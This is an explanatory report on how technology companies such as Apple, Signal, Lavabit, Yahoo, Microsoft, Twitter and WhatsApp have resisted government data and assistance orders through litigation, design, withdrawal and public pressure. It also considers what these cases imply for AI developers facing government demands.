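# How technology companies have resisted government orders, and what that implies for AI developers

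## What governments can demand from a company and how companies refuse

A federal grand jury in Washington, D.C., asked the messaging service Signal for records on 37 phone numbers. Signal keeps almost no data about its users and had something to hand over for six of the numbers. A court also barred the company for a year from telling anyone about the request. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union got the ban loosened in late 2025, and Signal (2026) then published the documents.

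Government requests to technology companies are routine. In the first half of 2017, US law enforcement sent Facebook 32,716 requests covering 52,280 accounts, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter on technology companies and surveillance. Companies usually comply, but when they refuse, the government has to decide how hard to push. State compulsion means a government order or threat that makes a company do something it would otherwise refuse. The penalties behind it are fines, prison, exclusion from government business or seizure.

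Most of the well-known disputes concern users' data. In 2026, however, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, disputed the terms on which the military could use those models. A government may want much more than customer records from a frontier AI developer like Anthropic, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models.

### Five kinds of demand

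Demands differ in how much of the company's own business the government takes over. The most limited is a demand for data the company already holds, like the one Signal received. An investigator serves a subpoena or a warrant, and the company searches its records and sends what it finds. In the US, the Stored Communications Act governs much of this process and makes compliance the safe choice. As Judge Pan (2023) explained for the federal appeals court in Washington in *In re: Sealed Case*, a provider can ask a judge to cancel or narrow an order that is unusually voluminous or burdensome, and a provider that complies gets immunity from liability for doing so.

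When a government has a phone or account it cannot unlock, it can seek a technical assistance order, which obliges the company to help investigators reach the data, sometimes by writing new software. In 2016 the FBI sought Apple's help with a terrorist's iPhone under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other powers.

A demand to change the product goes further, because it affects users who are not under suspicion. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to keep or build the ability to give access to data. Liberty (2026), a British civil rights group, describes these notices as a way to make companies alter their services so that the state can use its surveillance powers on those services. Apple received one about encrypted iCloud storage.

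The government may also want the product itself, on terms the company would not choose. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US law, lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill these "rated orders" before other work. The Pentagon's 2026 demand on Anthropic was also about the terms of supply. It concerned usage restrictions, the contract terms that forbid customers from using a model in certain ways.

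Finally, a government can demand ownership or control of the company. Nationalization means the state takes ownership of a company or its main assets. Soft nationalization means the state gains control without full ownership, through contracts, equity stakes, licences, vetting or officials inside the company. In 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck down the seizure within two months.

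One kind of demand can turn into another. In 2013 the FBI wanted the metadata (who wrote to whom, and when) of one user of Lavabit, a small email provider. Within five weeks a court had ordered Lavabit to hand over the keys that protected every user's email.

### Keys and end-to-end encryption

Encryption scrambles readable text using a key, which is a long number, so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. Many services use a pair of keys, one public and one private. In the Lavabit appeals ruling, *In re: Under Seal*, Judge Agee (2014) compared the public key to a self-locking padlock that anyone can snap shut on a box, and the private key to the one key that opens it.

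Suppose Ana sends Ben the message "Lunch at noon?" through a messaging company's server. In the older and still common arrangement, Ana's phone encrypts the message on its way to the server, which decrypts it, may store it, and encrypts it again for the trip to Ben. An eavesdropper on the line gets scrambled text, but the company can read the message, and so can any government that makes the company hand it over.

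When Ana messages Ben with end-to-end encryption, her phone encrypts the message with Ben's public key, and only his private key, which stays on his phone, can decrypt it. The company's server receives and forwards scrambled text such as "8fK2qzW0", so the company has no readable message to hand over, even under a valid warrant. Real systems add several steps, but still only the users hold the keys.

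The arrangement of a company's encryption keys also determines how many people one order exposes. Lavabit used five key pairs, one for each type of mail connection, for more than 400,000 users. Anyone with one of its private keys could have read the traffic tied to that key or posed as Lavabit's server. The trial judge found it reasonable to expect the government not to collect everyone's data, even though the keys would have let it do so. Levison, the owner, objected that handing them over would compromise all secure communication on his network. Both points can be true, and much of the argument over encryption is about how far to trust governments not to collect everyone's data when they have the means.

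When end-to-end encryption prevents a company from reading its users' messages, a government can still demand any metadata the company holds or order it to change its software. In reply to an earlier order, Signal (2021) said the only requested information it kept was the time an account was opened and the date it last connected. It also said most comparable services keep much more. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting, creates and stores the keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read what they store. Apple withdrew the setting in the UK in February 2025, and Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reported that this appears to have been its way of complying with the notice.

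### What makes refusal expensive

A court can hold a company that disobeys it in contempt. Civil contempt is meant to force compliance, so the fine runs until the company obeys. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and can send a person to prison. Levison knew from the first days of the Lavabit case that he could face criminal contempt. He gave up the keys two days after the court set a fine of $5,000 a day.

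Twitter's case in 2023 shows how quickly a court can make refusal expensive. Prosecutors had a warrant for records of Donald Trump's account and a gag order that kept Twitter from telling him. Twitter did not dispute the warrant, but it would not comply until a judge had ruled on the gag order. The judge set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling every day after that, and noted that Twitter had recently sold for more than $40 billion. Twitter finished handing over the records 51 hours late, which the court counted as three days, for a total fine of $350,000. That was a small sum for a company of that size, but by the twentieth day the total would have passed $52 billion, more than the price of the company.

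A gag order is a legal ban on revealing that a demand arrived. Under the Stored Communications Act, a judge must grant one if there is reason to believe that disclosure would endanger someone, help a suspect flee, lead someone to destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses, or, more broadly, seriously jeopardize an investigation or unduly delay a trial. In the Twitter case, the trial judge assumed that the strictest free-speech test applied and still upheld a 180-day ban on disclosing one warrant. All three appeals judges agreed.

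Gag orders protect investigations, but they also cut a company off from people who might take its side. Apple is legally barred from commenting on any notice, according to *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* by Privacy International, a campaign group that has brought its own case. In 2026 two members of the US Congress wrote to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. They said Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in detail with Congress, according to the tribunal's judgment, which quotes them (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). On 19 November 2026, almost two years after the first press reports by Martin's count, the tribunal confirmed for the first time that a notice existed. It has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful.

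Governments can also put pressure on a company through its users and staff. In December 2015 a Brazilian judge blocked WhatsApp, which about half the country used, for some 12 hours after it failed to obey two orders for information. A few months later the authorities jailed Diego Dzodan, the vice president for Latin America of its owner, Facebook, over WhatsApp data sought in a drug case. Facebook answered that WhatsApp was operationally separate and had no key to the messages, a defence that may be sound but did not keep him out of jail. An appeals judge freed Dzodan after nearly 24 hours and said that he should never have been arrested, according to Euronews' *Brazil jails Facebook executive for refusing to share WhatsApp data* (2016).

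Russia has used both methods on a larger scale. In February 2026 it blocked WhatsApp, which has about 100 million users there, while promoting a state-backed rival called MAX. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Meta (formerly Facebook) could resume service if it obeyed Russian law and entered talks (Sobhan 2026, *Russia moves to block WhatsApp, pushes state-backed rival*). In July Russia's main domestic security agency announced that Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, faced a charge of aiding terrorism and was on an international wanted list (CBS News, *Russia charges Telegram founder Pavel Durov with aiding terrorism, seeks his arrest*). Durov lives abroad, so for now the charge mostly limits where he can travel.

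A government can pressure a company by no longer buying from it. In the US, the government can bar a supplier's product from government work by designating it a supply chain risk, which is a finding that the product endangers government systems. The harm depends on how much the company or its customers sell to the government. Seizure hurts a company regardless of those sales, and it is the only form of pressure that also gives the government what it wanted.

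### Five ways to refuse

Much resistance happens before any open refusal. *Cooperation or Resistance?* discusses the work of the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who points out that companies have discretion over how critically they read a request, how much procedure they insist on, and how much they encrypt. Open refusal takes five main forms.

| Strategy | What the company does | What it tries to change |
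|---|---|---|
| Litigate | Asks a court to cancel or narrow the order | Its legal duty |
| Design out the ability to comply | Builds the product so that it holds no data or no keys | What it is able to hand over |
| Shut down | Closes the service | Whether there is a service left to give orders about |
| Leave | Withdraws a product from a country, or moves the company abroad | Which government has power over it |
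| Bargain in public | Takes the dispute to customers, the press or other governments | The political price of insisting |

Each strategy suits some demands better than others. Signal's design protects users almost completely against demands for data, but the British notice to Apple was a demand about the design itself. If a government takes over the company, a design protects users only until the new managers change it. Companies also combine strategies, which makes it hard to tell what worked. Apple withdrew its encryption setting from Britain and sued, while senior US officials pressed the British government in public and in private. If Britain makes concessions, no one outside the talks will be able to say with much confidence which of these actions was responsible.

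Companies do not always resist out of principle. In January 2006 Google refused a US government subpoena for the search queries of millions of users. Days later it launched a censored search engine in China, to loud criticism, and many commentators suspected that it had fought the subpoena to repair its reputation on privacy. *Cooperation or Resistance?* treats the profit motive as at least part of every such decision. A company that resists because customers reward it may stop resisting when they no longer do.

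### When a refusal has worked

Four questions separate a refusal that worked from one that only drew attention.

1. Did the company withhold the thing? The answer is often "in part". Google had to give up some of the records in 2006 and kept the rest.
2. Did the result last, or did a new law undo it? In 2016 Microsoft persuaded an appeals court that a US warrant did not reach emails on a server in Ireland. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires US providers to produce data wherever they store it.
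3. What did it cost the company and its users? These can be different bills. When Apple withdrew its setting from Britain, British users lost the protection.
4. Did it limit the government's power over other companies? A court ruling can do this. A clever design, on its own, protects only the people who use it.

A refusal can pass all four tests and still be wrong, because the tests do not settle who should decide. The British government holds that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

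Signal's response to its subpoena does well on the first three criteria. Investigators got two dates and times for each of six accounts and no messages, no new law has yet forced Signal to keep more data, and the visible burden was some legal work. But the response did not help users of services that keep more data. Twitter's refusal fails on every criterion. The company surrendered the records 13 days after the warrant's deadline and paid $350,000. It also left the law worse for other providers. The trial judge had worried that any provider could delay a warrant by contesting the gag order that came with it, and the appeals court's ruling now gives prosecutors a precedent against providers that try this.

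## Fighting the order in court

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and later died in a gunfight with the authorities. The FBI seized Farook's iPhone the next day under a search warrant. His employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to the search, but the FBI did not have the passcode.

Apple at first complied with four court orders, giving investigators Farook's online backups and other customer data, the Los Angeles Times reported. But the last backup was from October, and the FBI lost the chance to get a newer one when it told the county to change the phone's iCloud password, a mistake that its director, James Comey, later admitted to Congress. The FBI then asked Apple to write software that would let it guess the phone's passcode. When Apple declined, the government went to court.

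### The software the FBI wanted

On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge (a junior federal judge who handles warrants, among other things), ordered Apple to help. She signed the order the day prosecutors applied for it, without hearing from Apple, and gave the company five business days to object.

*Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, required Apple to disable a feature that could erase the phone's data after ten wrong passcode guesses, let the FBI submit guesses electronically instead of typing them in, and remove the delays that the phone's software adds between guesses. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 combinations, so without these protections a computer would find it quickly.

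The FBI could not write the software itself because iPhones run only software that carries Apple's signature. Apple makes the signature with a secret key, and the phone checks it before loading anything. The order suggested that Apple sign a file that would run in the phone's temporary memory, leave the stored data alone and work only on the phone with Farook's unique identifier. Apple could keep the phone on its premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses from a remote computer.

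Apple called the proposed software GovtOS. Erik Neuenschwander, its manager of user privacy, estimated that six to ten employees would need to spend most of their time on it for two to four weeks, which comes to at most 40 weeks of one person's work. They would have to shrink the operating system to fit into less memory, then test it, because changing one feature can break others.

Apple and the government also disagreed about whether the software would endanger other phones. In its reply brief, the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) argued that the file would merely disarm "a booby trap affixed to one door". If a thief changed the identifier to suit another phone, the signature would no longer match and the phone would reject the file. Neuenschwander replied that once GovtOS existed, Apple or an intruder with enough access to Apple's systems could adapt it to another phone of the same model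 in minutes.

Both descriptions were accurate. A stolen copy would have been useless without Apple's signature, but the design would not have stopped the government from bringing Apple more phones. Comey told Congress that he would "of course" do so, and Manhattan's district attorney spoke of thousands of devices.

### The test from New York Telephone

The leading case on how far the All Writs Act reaches is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). FBI agents had permission to install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled from a telephone line. To install it unnoticed, they needed to use the phone company's lines, which the company refused to provide. The Supreme Court upheld the order requiring the company to help by five votes to four. Courts drew three factors to weigh from the ruling: how close the company is to the matter under investigation, how heavy a burden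 the order imposes, and whether the government needs the company's help.

Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn applied this test to Apple before Pym could rule on the company's objections. Drug agents in New York had seized an iPhone from Jun Feng, a methamphetamine suspect, in June 2014, and waited more than a year to seek a search warrant. The phone ran iOS 7, an older operating system that Apple could already get past. Apple had unlocked phones for the government at least 70 times, and it supplied the technical wording it wanted in the court's order. But Orenstein would not sign the order without hearing from Apple. When Apple's first brief discussed only how hard the work would be, he asked the company whether the law allowed such an order at all.

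Feng pleaded guilty three days after the hearing. The government still wanted to search his phone to identify his customers and suppliers. On 29 February 2016, Orenstein ruled for Apple on all three factors (*Memorandum and Order*, 2016).

On closeness, the government relied on Apple's control over its phones, since Apple licenses the software, sends updates and decides what may run. In the California case the Justice Department added that Apple had deliberately designed the barriers and advertised them. Orenstein did not accept that a software licence connected Apple to a drug deal, noting that Feng had sold methamphetamine, not Apple's software. He also warned that, as more household products came to contain licensed software, the government's argument could be used to make every manufacturer help watch its customers. He distinguished Apple from the phone company in the 1977 case, which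 had barred access to its own property, because Apple was "merely declining to offer assistance".

The parties disagreed most about what counts as a burden. The Justice Department measured it in staff time, offered to pay, and pointed out that Apple had more than 100,000 employees. It relied on a 1980 ruling in which the federal appeals court for the western states upheld an order requiring a phone company to program twelve computers to trace calls. Apple (2016) replied that the phone company already had the tracing capability and used it for its own purposes, while GovtOS did not exist and Apple thought it too dangerous to create. The judges in 1980 had also warned that their ruling was narrow.

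Orenstein considered more than money and staff time when he weighed the burden on Apple. The Supreme Court had noted in 1977 that pen registers were not "offensive" to the phone company, which used them itself. Orenstein found that unlocking phones against its customers' wishes was now offensive to Apple, even if the company had come to that view late. He asked the government whether its reading of the law would let a court force a drug company that objected to capital punishment to supply drugs for executions. Government lawyers would say only that it depended on the facts. This hypothetical is close to the position of an AI developer that does not want to supply a model for a particular use.

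The government also failed to persuade Orenstein that it needed Apple's help. In July 2015, prosecutors in the same district had told another judge that the Department of Homeland Security had a tool for getting past iPhone passcodes. In Feng's case, they first said they could not get past the passcode without Apple, then said the tool might work but could erase the data. Orenstein held that the government had to prove necessity and that its statements were unreliable because they contradicted each other.

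### Whether silence from Congress is permission

Orenstein ruled against the government on the statute before weighing those factors. The All Writs Act allows orders that are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The government read that phrase to cover any order Congress had not forbidden. Apple argued that it excluded any power Congress had considered and declined to grant.

Much of the argument was about the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to keep their networks open to court-approved wiretaps. Under CALEA, police cannot dictate the design of equipment, and a carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. Apple argued that these limits showed Congress had decided to leave companies like it alone. The Justice Department answered that CALEA governs the interception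 of calls and messages in transit, not data stored on a phone. It also argued that the limits apply only to the powers CALEA creates and do not affect the courts' older powers.

Orenstein sided with Apple. He reasoned that if courts could order anything Congress had not banned, the phrase about usages and principles would add nothing to the statute. Congress could also no longer deny the executive a power simply by not passing a bill. It would have to pass a ban, and then find enough votes to override a veto.

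He also thought the government had gone to court because it expected to lose in Congress. On 8 October 2015, the day prosecutors applied for the order in Brooklyn, Comey told a Senate committee that the administration was not seeking legislation. Apple's brief cites an email from that August, obtained by *The Washington Post*, by Robert Litt, the intelligence community's top lawyer. Litt wrote that the mood in Congress was hostile but "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack", and he saw value in keeping options open.

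An appeals court might have reversed Orenstein on this point, because the dissenters in *New York Telephone* also argued that the courts should wait for Congress, and they lost. His finding on burden looks harder to overturn. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld the order partly because the phone company used pen registers itself and had to do very little work. Neither was true of Apple, particularly in the California case.

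### Code as speech

In California, Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. US courts had already held that computer code can be speech. Apple said that writing GovtOS would involve choices of language, structure and method, and that signing it would amount to endorsing software it thought dangerous. It argued that it had taken a public position on privacy when it designed its encryption, and that the government was demanding code that expressed the opposite view.

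The Justice Department doubted that purely functional code deserved this protection. It argued that no one outside Apple and the FBI would see the software, and that Apple could express whatever it liked in the code as long as the code worked. In its view, the order regulated conduct (removing a barrier from a phone) and affected speech only incidentally. Apple replied that the same reasoning would let the government make an artist paint a poster for a good cause.

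Apple's argument is weakest where the code only switches off a timer. It is stronger for the signature, because signing is how Apple tells a phone to trust the software. A court that accepted the argument in full would have trouble explaining why the government may order any technical work, since so much of it now involves code. Apple may have put its statutory arguments first partly for this reason, since they let the judge rule for Apple without deciding the constitutional question.

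### How the phones were opened

Pym never had to decide between the two sides. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, prosecutors told her that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later, the U.S. Department of Justice confirmed in *Government's Status Report* (2016) that the FBI had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. Eileen Decker, the US attorney, said that the government had ended the case "based solely" on the outside party's help, according to DW. Apple said that the government should never have brought the case, Courthouse News reported. On 29 March, Pym's one-page *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) cancelled her original order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot, meaning that there was nothing left to decide.

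The Brooklyn case ended in much the same way. The government appealed to a district judge in March. On 22 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist in the Execution*, it told the court that someone had supplied the passcode, and it withdrew its request.

Two years later the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) explained why the outside help had arrived so late. The FBI unit that got evidence off devices in criminal cases had failed to find a way in. A second unit, which developed hacking techniques for national security work, had a contractor that had worked on a method for many months and was almost 90 percent finished. The head of the second unit said he began calling contractors only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before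 prosecutors went to court. He asked this contractor to prioritize the work. The contractor had a possible solution by 16 March and demonstrated it to the FBI's leaders four days later.

The head of the hacking unit said no one had asked him sooner because of an old rule that kept classified tools out of criminal cases. The head of the unit that handled criminal evidence denied that there was such a rule and believed his engineer had asked everyone, though he could not confirm it. The inspector general found that neither Comey nor the prosecutors had misled anyone, because the FBI had no way to open the phone when he testified or when they first filed, but that the search for a way to open it had been poorly coordinated.

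This makes the government's claim of necessity look much weaker than it did in court. The U.S. Department of Justice had told Pym that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help. That statement was honest, but it was out of date within five weeks. Apple had correctly argued in its reply brief that outsiders were already close to a solution. The head of the hacking unit also recalled that his counterpart "was definitely not happy" that the case against Apple could not continue. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, had said publicly that the FBI wanted a legal precedent more than it wanted the phone. The recollection fits Clarke's suspicion, but one official's account of another's mood is weak evidence of the motives of the FBI's leaders.

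No appeals court ruled in either case. The cases left open whether the All Writs Act can make a company write software that does not yet exist, whether CALEA rules that out, and whether such an order is compelled speech. Other judges may follow Orenstein's opinion if they find it persuasive, but a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

More recent appeals court rulings on unlocking phones have concerned suspects rather than manufacturers. In 2024 the appeals court for the western states ruled that police could use a suspect's thumb to open his phone. In January 2025 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *United States v. Brown* that making a suspect unlock a phone with his thumbprint had violated his right not to incriminate himself. Apple could not have relied on that right, because no one was accusing it of a crime.

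### Yahoo and the secret directives

Unlike Apple, Yahoo had to fight in secret, and the government had a stronger legal position. The Protect America Act of 2007 let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence direct companies to help with surveillance of people they reasonably believed to be outside the United States, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused to comply with directives it received in November 2007, and the government took it to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in private.

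The legal question in Yahoo's case was whether this surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, when it collected Americans' communications. In April 2008 the court ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo appealed and asked to delay compliance until the appeal was decided, but the court refused. The government then proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, which would have totaled about $1.8 billion after ten weeks. Yahoo began to comply in May.

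In August 2008 the appeals court for these cases, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, ruled against Yahoo. It accepted that the company could argue for its customers' rights in court. But it held that surveillance of foreign powers for national security did not need an ordinary warrant, and that the government's safeguards made these searches reasonable. The court published a censored version of the ruling in January 2009 that did not name Yahoo. The company's role became public only in 2013, and the government released most of the documents in 2014.

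Yahoo's refusal probably helped the government. *The Washington Post* reported in 2014 that officials had used the ruling to persuade other technology companies that the demands were constitutional. A company with doubts in 2009 could no longer say that no court had approved the program, and Yahoo could not tell it how the argument had gone. Yahoo's lawyer in the case, Marc Zwillinger, was on Apple's legal team eight years later.

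### Microsoft's emails in Ireland

Microsoft won a case on a narrower question. In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant in a drug investigation for a customer's emails. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin, arguing that a warrant under the Stored Communications Act did not reach data in another country. The government said the server's location did not matter because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States.

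Microsoft lost twice in the lower courts. It then agreed with the government to a finding of contempt without a fine, which let it appeal. In July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft without dissent. US courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise. The judges decided that the relevant provisions were meant to protect users' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Ireland, where Microsoft would seize the emails.

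Microsoft chose a data centre according to the country a customer claimed to live in, and it did not check. Under the ruling, a criminal in New York could therefore have put his emails beyond the reach of a US warrant by lying about where he lived. Judge Gerard Lynch, who agreed with the outcome, urged Congress to rewrite the law. Some judges elsewhere refused to follow the ruling and ordered Google to produce data it stored abroad.

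The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but Congress changed the law before the Court ruled. On 23 March President Trump signed a large spending bill that included the CLOUD Act, which made the server's location irrelevant. The government obtained a new warrant a week later. On 17 April the Supreme Court declared the case moot and vacated the appeals court's ruling, so Microsoft lost its legal precedent as well as its fight to withhold the emails.

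Microsoft, which had supported the CLOUD Act, did not count this as a defeat. The act also lets companies challenge a warrant that conflicts with the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States. Microsoft's lawsuit had helped make the old law unworkable, and both the company and the government wanted a new one. The act was less favorable to Microsoft's foreign customers, because it gave US investigators the power that Microsoft had spent more than four years denying them.

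### Twitter and the right to report numbers

Twitter's longest case was about whether it could publish the exact number of national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013. The government allowed companies to publish only ranges, such as 0 to 249. Several other companies, including Google and Microsoft, had sued to disclose more and settled in January 2014 for the right to report in ranges. Twitter thought this was too little and sued in October 2014, arguing that the limits violated its freedom of speech.

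The trial judge at first refused to rule for the government, but did so in 2020 after reading a classified explanation of the harm that exact figures could do. In March 2023 the appeals court for the western states upheld her decision in *Twitter v. Garland*. The judges applied the strictest free-speech test and still found the limits constitutional, because hostile governments could learn from exact figures which services the United States was watching and how closely. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

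The companies that settled were allowed within months to report, in ranges, how many national security requests they received. Twitter litigated for more than nine years and could still report only ranges at the end. Its case also produced an appeals court ruling that upholds the limits.

### What a lawsuit buys

The table shows how these cases fare on the report's four tests and how long each case lasted. All the companies also paid legal fees, which were small for businesses of their size.

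| Case | Time taken | Did the company withhold it? | Did the result last? | Cost beyond legal fees | Effect on other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, San Bernardino | 6 weeks | Yes, but the FBI got the data another way | No ruling, and no later law required the software | None imposed | None in law |
| Apple, Brooklyn | 6½ months | Yes, but the government got the passcode | The opinion binds no other judge | None imposed | A ruling to cite |
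| Yahoo | 9 months | For about six months | No | Threat of escalating fines | Worse |
| Microsoft | 4 years 4 months | Yes, until the law changed | No | Contempt finding, no fine | Better for under two years |
| Twitter's exact figures | 9 years 3 months | Not applicable: it wanted to publish | It lost | None imposed | Worse |

A lawsuit mainly gives a company time, and only if the company can put off compliance while the case runs. Apple faced no fine while Pym considered its objections, and Microsoft negotiated to avoid one. Yahoo had to hand over data during its appeal, so even a win would have come too late to protect the users whose data it had already handed over.

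Public cases also attract allies. While Apple was in court, Ashton Carter, the defense secretary, called encryption "absolutely essential" and said he did not believe in back doors. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the National Security Agency and the CIA, also supported unbreakable encryption. Their support undercut the idea that national security considerations all favored one side. Yahoo could not seek such allies because it could not tell anyone that its case existed.

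Whether a court victory lasts depends largely on Congress. In April 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a draft bill that would have made companies produce readable data on a court's order. It never became law, partly because officials and legislators disagreed about encryption, so Apple did not have to fight the same demand under a new statute. In Microsoft's case, the company and the government wanted roughly the same bill, and it passed within a month of the Supreme Court hearing. A court victory is therefore safest when the question divides legislators, and vulnerable when the ruling leaves a gap in the law that almost everyone wants to close.

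The government may also stop needing the company. The FBI's contractor ended Apple's case without settling the legal question. In 2020, the FBI publicly pressed Apple to help open the phones of a gunman who had killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, then opened them without Apple. The government might likewise drop a case against an AI developer if a rival's model is good enough. If it is not, the government has reason to demand more of the developer. In a footnote to its brief against Apple, the Justice Department said that if writing the software was too much work, Apple could hand over its source code and signing key and the FBI would write it. Prosecutors cited the contempt ruling against Lavabit in support. An AI developer that objects to the work of adapting a model could get the same offer for its model weights, the numbers learned in training, which would let the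 government run and retrain the model itself.

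## Building systems the company itself cannot open

Apple could refuse the FBI in the San Bernardino case because, 17 months earlier, it had redesigned its operating system so that it could no longer extract data from locked iPhones. Until iOS 8 came out in September 2014, police with a warrant could send Apple a locked iPhone and get back much of what was on it. In San Bernardino, the FBI therefore had to ask Apple to write new software.

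### What changed in iOS 8

An iPhone encrypts its storage, so reading the files requires the key. Under iOS 7 the phone could compute the keys to the data in most of Apple's own apps from a secret number in its chip, without the owner's passcode. Apple could therefore start a locked phone with software it had signed and copy the files as the phone decrypted them. Apple (2015) told the Brooklyn court that this worked for some files in its own apps, but not for email, calendar entries or anything in other companies' apps.

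iOS 8 mixed the passcode into the calculation. The chip's number never leaves the phone and Apple has no copy of the passcode, so the only way to compute the key is to enter the right passcode on that particular phone. Apple also made each attempt slow, at about 80 milliseconds. At that speed a computer would need about 13 minutes to try every four-digit passcode, once the erase feature and the extra delays were gone. Six random lower-case letters and digits could hold out for more than five years, so the owner's choice of passcode matters a good deal.

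Apple announced that it was now "not technically feasible" for it to answer warrants for data on these phones, though the change did not cover copies in iCloud (Geier, 2014). A year later, fewer than one in ten Apple devices in the US still ran the older software. Apple also had a commercial interest in not extracting data. It told the Brooklyn judge that having to do so could "substantially tarnish the Apple brand" (MacRumors, *Apple Reiterates Inability to Unlock iOS Devices Running iOS 8 or Higher*, 2015).

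The Manhattan District Attorney responded by proposing a bill that would have required companies to make phones searchable under a warrant. Congress did not pass it.

### What a messaging company holds

Apple does not need to know what is on a customer's phone. A messaging company has a harder problem, because it cannot carry messages between people without knowing something about them.

With end-to-end encryption, the company's server still gives out users' public keys. Ana's phone fetches Ben's key, uses it to agree on a secret with his phone, and derives a new key for each message from that secret. The server also holds each scrambled message until Ben's phone comes online, then deletes it.

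If the police arrive with a warrant the next day, the company can truthfully say that it has only Ben's phone number, his public key and whatever it chose to record about the delivery. A company with a master key would have to hand over everything it had stored or, like Lavabit, fight over the key.

The weak point is the server's list of public keys. If the company gave Ana a false key for Ben, it could read her messages and pass them on without either of them noticing. In 2018 officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed a similar method, in which a service would silently add the police to a chat. Signal and WhatsApp let users compare codes that would reveal a swapped key, but most people never check them. When a company says it cannot read messages, it means it cannot do so with the software it runs today.

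### Signal's two timestamps

In the first half of 2016, a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed Open Whisper Systems, which then developed Signal, for information about two phone numbers. The FBI wanted names, addresses, payment details, call records, accounts linked through cookies, past IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) and any other contact information since the accounts opened. The ACLU's *Open Whisper Documents* (2016) reproduces the request.

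One of the two numbers had no Signal account. For the other, the company sent the times when the user opened the account and when it last connected to Signal's servers. The Washington Times (2016) quoted the company's lawyer, Brett Kaufman, on its failure to provide more: "It's just that it couldn't." This was true only because Signal had decided long before not to keep further records.

Kaufman also told the FBI that it needed a court order or a search warrant, rather than a subpoena, for some of the material it requested. No judge had to rule on this, because Signal did not have the material. The company still had to negotiate over a year-long gag order that covered the whole subpoena. The government agreed to loosen it, and on 29 September a judge allowed Signal to publish the documents with the identifying details blacked out.

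A later California subpoena again asked for a target's name, contacts, groups and calls, and Signal sent the same two timestamps. But prosecutors seem to have learned from Signal's replies. The Washington grand jury that asked about 37 phone numbers requested only the two items Signal keeps, which Signal read as growing awareness of how little data it has.

### Brazil blocks WhatsApp

Brazilian judges did not accept the same answer from WhatsApp, which finished introducing end-to-end encryption in April 2016. Moncau reports in *Supreme Court, Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 403/2016* that judges in four criminal cases ordered telecoms companies to block the app, and that three of the blocks took effect. Higher courts ended all three early.

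| Block | Length ordered | Actual length | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, São Paulo state | 48 hours | About 12 hours | An appeals judge |
| May 2016, Sergipe state | 72 hours | About 24 hours | An appeals judge |
| July 2016, Rio de Janeiro state | Until WhatsApp complied | Part of a day | The president of the Supreme Court |

Marcel Montalvão, the judge who ordered the May block, had also ordered the arrest of the Facebook executive Diego Dzodan in March, as IRIS's *Why is WhatsApp blocked again?* (2016) noted. After his release, Dzodan said that WhatsApp did not store messages after delivering them and could not intercept them because of encryption. The encryption mattered more, because in the two cases whose records became public, investigators wanted to read messages in real time, and not storing old ones was no defence against that.

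The blocks hurt ordinary users far more than they hurt WhatsApp. In December the app had about 100 million users in Brazil, where calls and texts were expensive. Some users also evaded the blocks. Psiphon (2016), which makes a tool for getting around censorship, reported that its user base in Brazil tripled within a day of the May block.

Ricardo Lewandowski, then president of the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal), restored WhatsApp on 19 July, the day of the third block. His order, which the court reproduced in a later report, called a nationwide shutdown disproportionate and found that it appeared to violate freedom of expression. In support, he cited the lower judge's own figure that 76 percent of Brazil's mobile subscribers used the app regularly. He also noted that courts had begun to send legal notices over WhatsApp. But he left open whether WhatsApp had to reveal messages, which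 he thought too technical a question for an emergency ruling.

So WhatsApp owed its quick rescue to its popularity. Lewandowski's reasoning would have given far less protection to an encrypted app with 50,000 users.

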